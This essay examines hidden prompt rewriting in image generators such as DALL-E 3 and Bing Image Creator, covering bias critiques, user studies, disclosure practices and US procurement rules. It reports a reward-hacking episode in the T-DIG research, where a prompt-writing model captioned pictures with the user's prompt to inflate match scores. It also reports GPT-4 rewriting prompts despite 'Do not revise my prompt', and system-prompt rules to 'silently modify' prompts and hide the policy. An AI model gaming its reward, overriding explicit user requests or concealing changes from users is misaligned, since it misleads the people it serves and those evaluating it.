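Critics objected to this approach as soon as users discovered it in DALL-E 2. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told New Scientist that it was "a sticking plaster, it's just making it seem less biased". She thought the real problem was the culture that produced the training pictures, which a technical fix doesn't change.

Offert and Phan put the argument more sharply, writing that OpenAI's technique "did not fix the model but the user". They meant that DALL-E 2 still associated "firefighter" with a white man, and that OpenAI had only changed what the user asked for. They thought the model's preference for white people accurately reflected the pictures that have dominated Western culture, and argued that adding keywords concealed this and let OpenAI carry on as before. But they accepted that anyone comparing pictures from before and after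 the change would have seen a concrete improvement.

Retraining an image model is slow because a company has to find or relabel many pictures, train the model again and then test it. Changing a system prompt takes minutes, so rewriting prompts was a practical response to a problem that OpenAI found in a trial shortly before release.

Some default is also unavoidable, because a picture of a firefighter has to show somebody. If the service adds no words, who appears depends on the training pictures. Raghavan made a similar point about Gemini, saying that its users come from all over the world and may want to see a range of people when they ask for football players. OpenAI conceded that its own default might not match the population of "every, or even any, specific culture".

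The critics are right about how the technique works. Brookings' 20 pictures of successful white men show what DALL-E 3 drew when the prompt didn't specify otherwise. But this argues more against relying on rewriting alone than against using it at all, because someone who needs a picture of a doctor today can't wait for a new model. OpenAI had also changed DALL-E 3's training by loosening its filters for sexual content, which had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. It did this partly to reduce the model's bias against drawing women.

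### Newer approaches

GPT-4o's results suggest that a better model can improve both diversity and accuracy. According to OpenAI, 67 percent of the individuals GPT-4o drew were white, down from 90 percent for DALL-E 3, and 79 percent were male, down from 86 percent. OpenAI also ran each prompt 20 times and counted how many prompts produced people of different races across those runs. Among prompts for individuals, that share rose from 52 percent to 85 percent.

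GPT-4o also did better on prompts such as "The founding fathers", where an accurate picture isn't diverse, drawing the expected people 97 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for DALL-E 3. In the DoFaiR study, adding diversity phrases to every prompt had made historical pictures less accurate, but GPT-4o improved on both diversity and accuracy. OpenAI didn't say how much of the improvement came from training and how much from instructions.

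OpenAI said it would continue with training, including by adding more diverse examples in the later stages. It also pointed to personalization settings, and eventually wanted the people in its pictures to suit the user's location. Neither OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) gives any results on the race or gender of the people in the newer models' pictures, so it is hard to tell how far this has gone.

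Another option is to keep rewriting prompts but check the facts first. Wan and colleagues had a language model look up who took part in a historical event before the diversity phrase took effect. Accuracy about which races were present rose to about 69 percent, higher than DALL-E 3's accuracy with no diversity phrase. But the lookup adds a step before each picture, and OpenAI had already rejected a second rewrite partly because of the delay.

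A third approach lets users decide what should vary. In *T-DIG*, Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) built a system that shows a user several pictures made from the same prompt. The user then types what should be different. For pictures of people at a table with laptops, one participant wanted a different camera angle and another wanted to vary "people's ethnicity". A language model writes a separate prompt for each new picture, and the image model stays unchanged.

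Across four image models, this more than doubled the variety in whatever the user had asked to change, and the pictures matched the original prompt almost as well as before. In a trial in which people made 405 such requests, 89 percent of users found asking for variations more useful than accepting the first set of pictures.

The researchers also ran into a problem that Bing users might recognize. They trained the language model by rewarding prompts that led to varied pictures and penalizing those whose pictures no longer matched the user's request. At one point the model began writing prompts that put the user's own prompt in the picture as a caption, which raised the matching score but made the pictures worse. The researchers solved this by adding a penalty for pictures that people would like less.

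T-DIG still rewrites prompts, so Offert and Phan's point that this leaves the model unfixed applies to it too. Khanuja and colleagues warn that people could use it to produce stereotyped pictures. T-DIG also doesn't help a user who accepts the first set of pictures, because those still show whatever the image model draws by default.

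## Should users have been told that their prompts were changed?

Users should have been told that their prompts were changed. The simplest way would have been to let them see the revised prompt behind each picture, as OpenAI did in ChatGPT. There is no record of Microsoft doing this on the Image Creator page, where people first saw the stray text.

| Product | What the company had published about rewriting | Could users read the revised prompt? |
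|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, July 2022 | It used a technique to make people more diverse, with no details | No |
| ChatGPT with DALL-E 3, October 2023 | ChatGPT rewrote prompts, partly to diversify people | Yes, by clicking on a picture |
| OpenAI's developer interface, November 2023 | GPT-4 rewrote every prompt, for safety and better pictures | Yes, it came back with the picture |
| Microsoft's Azure service, by 2024 | A language model enriched prompts, partly for diversity | Yes, it came back with the picture |
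| Bing Image Creator, October 2023 | Microsoft used unspecified technology against bias | No known example |

ChatGPT users could see the rewritten prompts only if they knew where to look. Willison found that the prompts appeared when he clicked on the pictures, but on a phone he had to turn the screen sideways first. In the hidden system prompt, OpenAI told ChatGPT to summarize the prompts for the user in plain text, but in a hidden message that arrived with the finished pictures, OpenAI told it never to list them. OpenAI may have wanted a short summary instead of four long paragraphs.

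Other instructions were more clearly about secrecy. If a user named a recent artist, ChatGPT was supposed to describe the artist's style instead and "make no mention of this policy". It was also supposed to "silently modify" prompts that named real people, even if the user had asked for no changes. The rule about descent and gender had no such wording.

OpenAI told programmers about the rewriting but was vague about what it changed. On 6 November, OpenAI's *What's new with DALL·E 3?* (2023) said that GPT-4 would rewrite all their prompts because detailed prompts produce better pictures, and that they couldn't turn this off "at the moment". Another passage from OpenAI's documentation, which a developer quoted in the forum thread *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, adds safety as a reason and explains where to find the revised prompt. Neither explanation mentions race or gender, so programmers had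 to read the revised prompts to discover those changes. Microsoft was more direct on Azure, where it listed "more diverse" images as a goal, but it didn't let customers switch off or customize the rewriting either.

### What Microsoft said about Bing

In October 2022, when Image Creator still ran on DALL-E 2, Microsoft wrote that it had "applied additional technology to address biases" in generated images, but didn't say what the technology was. "Additional" might mean that Microsoft had added its own technology to OpenAI's technique, or only that the technology supplemented the blocklists and filters Microsoft had just described.

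In the same month, Ben-Zur made the stranger promise that Microsoft would not show "any of the text strings used as input within the images". This could mean that the pictures wouldn't contain lettering from the prompt, perhaps to stop people making fake signs or slogans. Or it could mean only that Microsoft wouldn't print the prompt on the picture as a label.

On the first reading, "Ethinically Ambigaus" is close to what Microsoft had promised to prevent. But that promise was about DALL-E 2. A year later Microsoft was advertising DALL-E 3's more accurate lettering, so it had presumably dropped the policy. On either reading, Ben-Zur didn't tell users that Microsoft might add words to their prompts.

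Microsoft's February 2024 document on Copilot in Bing was the closest it came to telling users that their prompts were changed. Microsoft (2024) said that people would be able to see the enriched prompts in their chat history and delete them. It also said that the added details came from the AI model, not from anything Microsoft knew about the user.

That was a reasonable way to disclose rewriting, but it applied to chat. According to the same document, people could also make pictures on the homepage of Designer, the new name for Image Creator. Someone who went there directly presumably had no chat history to check. The document also dates from four months after the first pictures with the stray phrase, so it doesn't show what Image Creator's users could see in October 2023.

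### The case for rewriting quietly

A short prompt leaves almost every detail of a picture open. In *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, a developer had asked for a happy child named Kate making pizza with her friends. The revised prompt made Kate Caucasian and gave each of her four friends a different ethnicity. If GPT-4 hadn't chosen these details, the image model would have, also without the user asking it to.

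The service also has to choose details such as the color of a kitchen or the toppings on a pizza, and nobody expects a notice about those. OpenAI had already influenced every picture by filtering the training images and rewriting their captions. A warning that appeared only when GPT-4 added words could mislead people into thinking that pictures without it were free of OpenAI's influence.

OpenAI could also say that it had described the practice publicly. It admitted in its system card that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning, carry its own biases and go against what users wanted. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* called the process "a stealth moderation system" while OpenAI was still rolling out the model.

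Showing every change would have cluttered the product too. One developer's seven-word prompt for a painting of a sunflower with bees came back as a description of about 90 words. ChatGPT made four pictures by default, so a user might have had to scroll past four such paragraphs after each request. Most users of a free picture generator probably don't want to read them.

Avoiding clutter is a good reason to put the revised prompt behind a click, but not to withhold it. The comparison with kitchen colors is weaker. OpenAI had a deliberate policy about race and gender because it knew that people cared how its pictures represented them, and users had the same reason to want to know about the policy.

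Publishing a system card also isn't the same as telling users. The developer who asked for Kate's picture had "happened to stumble upon" the added ethnicities and wanted OpenAI to disclose the practice explicitly. By then the system card had been public for at least a month. If a programmer who was reading revised prompts didn't know about the practice, someone making memes on Bing was unlikely to. The card also described OpenAI's use of DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, so a Bing user who found it still wouldn't have known what Microsoft was doing.

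Another developer in the thread replied that customers could look at the pictures and go elsewhere if they didn't like them. That works for customers who only care about the result, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know why the result is wrong.

### The case against

When people don't know that a service is rewriting their prompts, they have to guess why a picture looks strange. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI, told New Scientist in 2022 that without transparency "there's always going to be speculation" about what a company has done and how it could do better. The arguments over the Homer picture fit her prediction. If Bing had shown revised prompts, @lovecrypt could have settled those arguments on 2 October 2023 by posting one.

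Aitken also said that secrecy makes it hard for the public to judge how much bias a model has inherited from its training data. A run of varied pictures might come from a fairly balanced model or from a very unbalanced one that has been given a corrective instruction. When Furze tested Bing, he could only infer a hidden rule from the faces in the pictures.

Users also need to know about a change before they can correct it. In the forum thread *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a developer asked for OpenAI's logo on a green background. GPT-4 rewrote the prompt to describe an emblem depicting "the concept of openness and artificial intelligence", and the result was a green coin with a dollar sign. The developer could see what had gone wrong by reading the revised prompt, but a Bing user would have seen only the image.

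A user who knew that the service added race terms to vague prompts could have stated the character's race or supplied a caption. Either would probably have helped keep the words "ethnically ambiguous" out of the picture. Without knowing this, the user might have kept generating new pictures and hoping for a better one.

Developers in the thread mostly wanted a way to turn the rewriting off. The developer with the sunflower prompt had tried adding "Do not revise my prompt", but GPT-4 revised it anyway. An OpenAI employee who worked on DALL-E 3 then suggested telling GPT-4 that the user needed to test the tool with extremely simple prompts and that it should use them as they were. This worked for the sunflower prompt, although others had mixed results with similar wording. The employee promised to tell the team that people wanted more control.

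It's a little absurd that customers had to pretend they were running a test to have their prompts used as written. But they could at least check whether this had worked, because the interface returned the revised prompt.

### Does rewriting get in the user's way?

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes a December 2023 experiment which suggests that rewriting prompts can make pictures worse when people know exactly what they want. Each participant received one of 15 target pictures and had 25 minutes to recreate it by writing prompts, with a minimum of ten attempts. Participants earned $4, plus an $8 bonus if their best picture was among the top 20 percent.

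The final sample had 1,893 people. The researchers randomly gave each person DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 with its normal rewriting, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction telling GPT-4 to leave the prompt alone. Nobody knew that the system might change their prompts. Software then scored how closely each picture resembled the target.

DALL-E 3 beat DALL-E 2 by 0.0164 points on this scale when GPT-4 mostly left the prompts alone, but by only 0.0069 points with normal rewriting. Rewriting removed 58 percent of the newer model's advantage, with a margin of error from 40 to 76 percent. Both differences are small, and the larger is about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers read the revised prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning.

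Even when instructed to leave prompts alone, GPT-4 changed 59 percent of them. On a scale where 100 means identical text, the average similarity between the original and revised prompts was 77 with the instruction and 44 without it. The experiment therefore compares heavy rewriting with lighter rewriting, and turning rewriting off completely might have made a bigger difference.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that expanded prompts gave better matches, because the tasks were different. OpenAI's judge compared each picture with a short request, so extra details were harmless unless they conflicted with it. Jahani and colleagues compared each picture with a specific target, so a wrong detail counted against the user. Someone who types "a firefighter" with no particular picture in mind is closer to OpenAI's test, while the person who wanted Homer Simpson in a particular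 meme is closer to the experiment by Jahani and colleagues.

In the experiment, about half of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 came from people writing better prompts for it, which they learned to do mostly through trial and error. Hidden rewriting probably makes this learning harder, because a person can change one word and get a picture from a prompt in which GPT-4 has changed twenty others.

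Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, tested diversity rewriting more directly. They asked 29 students at an American university to make collages of ten pictures about a subject such as "a Syrian refugee" or "World War II", using four image generators in turn:

- A plain version sent the prompt straight to the image model.
- A "diverse" version had GPT-3.5 rewrite the prompt first, using the rule about descent and gender from the leaked DALL-E instructions.
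- A version with suggestions offered several more detailed prompts, which the student could choose from and edit.
- An "agonistic" version, named after a political theory that values open disagreement, searched Wikipedia for disputed aspects of the subject. It then offered several interpretations with reasons for each, and the student chose one.

Students felt less in control with the diverse version than with the plain one. When they ranked the versions for control, 92 percent put the one with suggestions above the diverse one, and 86 percent put the agonistic one above it. They also found the diverse version opaque and inauthentic. Although the rewriting made its pictures more diverse, students slightly less often cited diversity as a reason for using them than they did with the plain version.

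One student objected when the diverse version drew people of various races signing the Declaration of Independence. The agonistic version also produced signers who weren't white, but its explanation referred to Haiti's declaration, and the student realized they had assumed the prompt meant the American one. The explanation helped, but the second set of pictures also made more historical sense.

This was a small study of students at one university, and everyone used the plain version first, which could have affected the ratings. The diverse version was also cruder than ChatGPT. It used a different image model and an older language model, and Shaw and colleagues describe giving it only the rule about descent and gender, without the exceptions for memes and fictional characters.

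Neither study compared hidden rewriting with the same rewriting shown to users. Shaw and colleagues' more popular versions explained more, but they also gave students a choice, which may have mattered more. People might resent a rewritten prompt just as much if they could read it but not change it, which would be an argument for an off switch as well as disclosure.

Both teams also had to work around the rewriting. Jahani and colleagues couldn't fully suppress it, and Shaw and colleagues chose an openly available image model partly to avoid the hidden rewriting in OpenAI's interface. This supports Aitken's point about outsiders, although researchers using OpenAI's interface could read the revised prompts.

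### What the companies disclose now

Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 from Azure on 4 March 2026. Under its current rule for the remaining models, Microsoft's prompt transformation isn't available for any model that doesn't return a revised prompt, so customers can tell from the response whether the feature applies.

Image Creator still offered DALL-E 3 in August 2026, alongside GPT-4o and Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.5-Flash. The service's *Frequently asked questions* doesn't mention prompt rewriting. It tells users to write detailed prompts themselves, and shows how to turn "astronaut" into a long description of someone in a glowing plasma suit.

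The omission is odd because Microsoft explains other hidden steps on the same page. For example, it warns users that they may get a saved picture from someone else's similar prompt instead of a new one. If Image Creator still rewrites prompts, Microsoft could easily add a sentence saying so there.

OpenAI's position is less clear. In May 2026, *Images*, its reference page for programmers, still listed DALL-E 3 beside the GPT image models. The newer models accept prompts of up to 32,000 characters, compared with 4,000 for DALL-E 3, so users can specify far more themselves. But writing a longer prompt doesn't let them see what the service has added, and it's uncertain how much of this ChatGPT now shows its users.

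### Does American law require disclosure?

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers in pictures. The order bars federal agencies from buying language models whose developers intentionally build in ideological judgments, unless the user asks for those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

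The order treats manipulating racial representation as one of these ideological practices. An instruction to diversify the people in pictures could therefore break the rule if it were hidden, but might be acceptable if users could easily read it. The order also requires models to prioritize historical accuracy, so disclosing the instruction wouldn't excuse a historically inaccurate picture.

Vendors don't have to publish their system prompts. They can show that they comply with the order by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, test results or other documents. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask every vendor for a usage policy, a summary document such as a system card, guidance for users and a way to report problems. Agencies that think they need more may ask for items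 from a longer list, which includes system prompts.

One item on that longer list fits Bing closely. When a vendor sells another company's model, an agency can ask what the vendor has added, including its own system prompts and filters. If Microsoft had answered that question in October 2023, it would have cleared up most of the uncertainty about who wrote "ethnically ambiguous".

Image generators are a borderline case. The order defines a language model as one that produces text. That would cover GPT-4 when it rewrites a prompt but probably not DALL-E 3 when it draws the picture. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to apply its guidance to image tools "where practicable". The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

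Agencies have started to apply the policy. The Department of Energy (2026) told its purchasing staff about the guidance in May, and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, has proposed a standard contract clause. The clause would also bind developers further down the supply chain, which could include a company like OpenAI when another firm sells OpenAI's model (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). But it would exempt language models inside common commercial products, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. The agency was accepting comments until 3 August 2026.

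Lawfare, a website about law and national security, criticized the December guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and giving them flexibility over what to disclose. Vendors give the information to the agency buying the model, which has no general duty to pass it on to the public. None of these rules would require Microsoft to tell someone using the free Image Creator at home that it had added words to their prompt.
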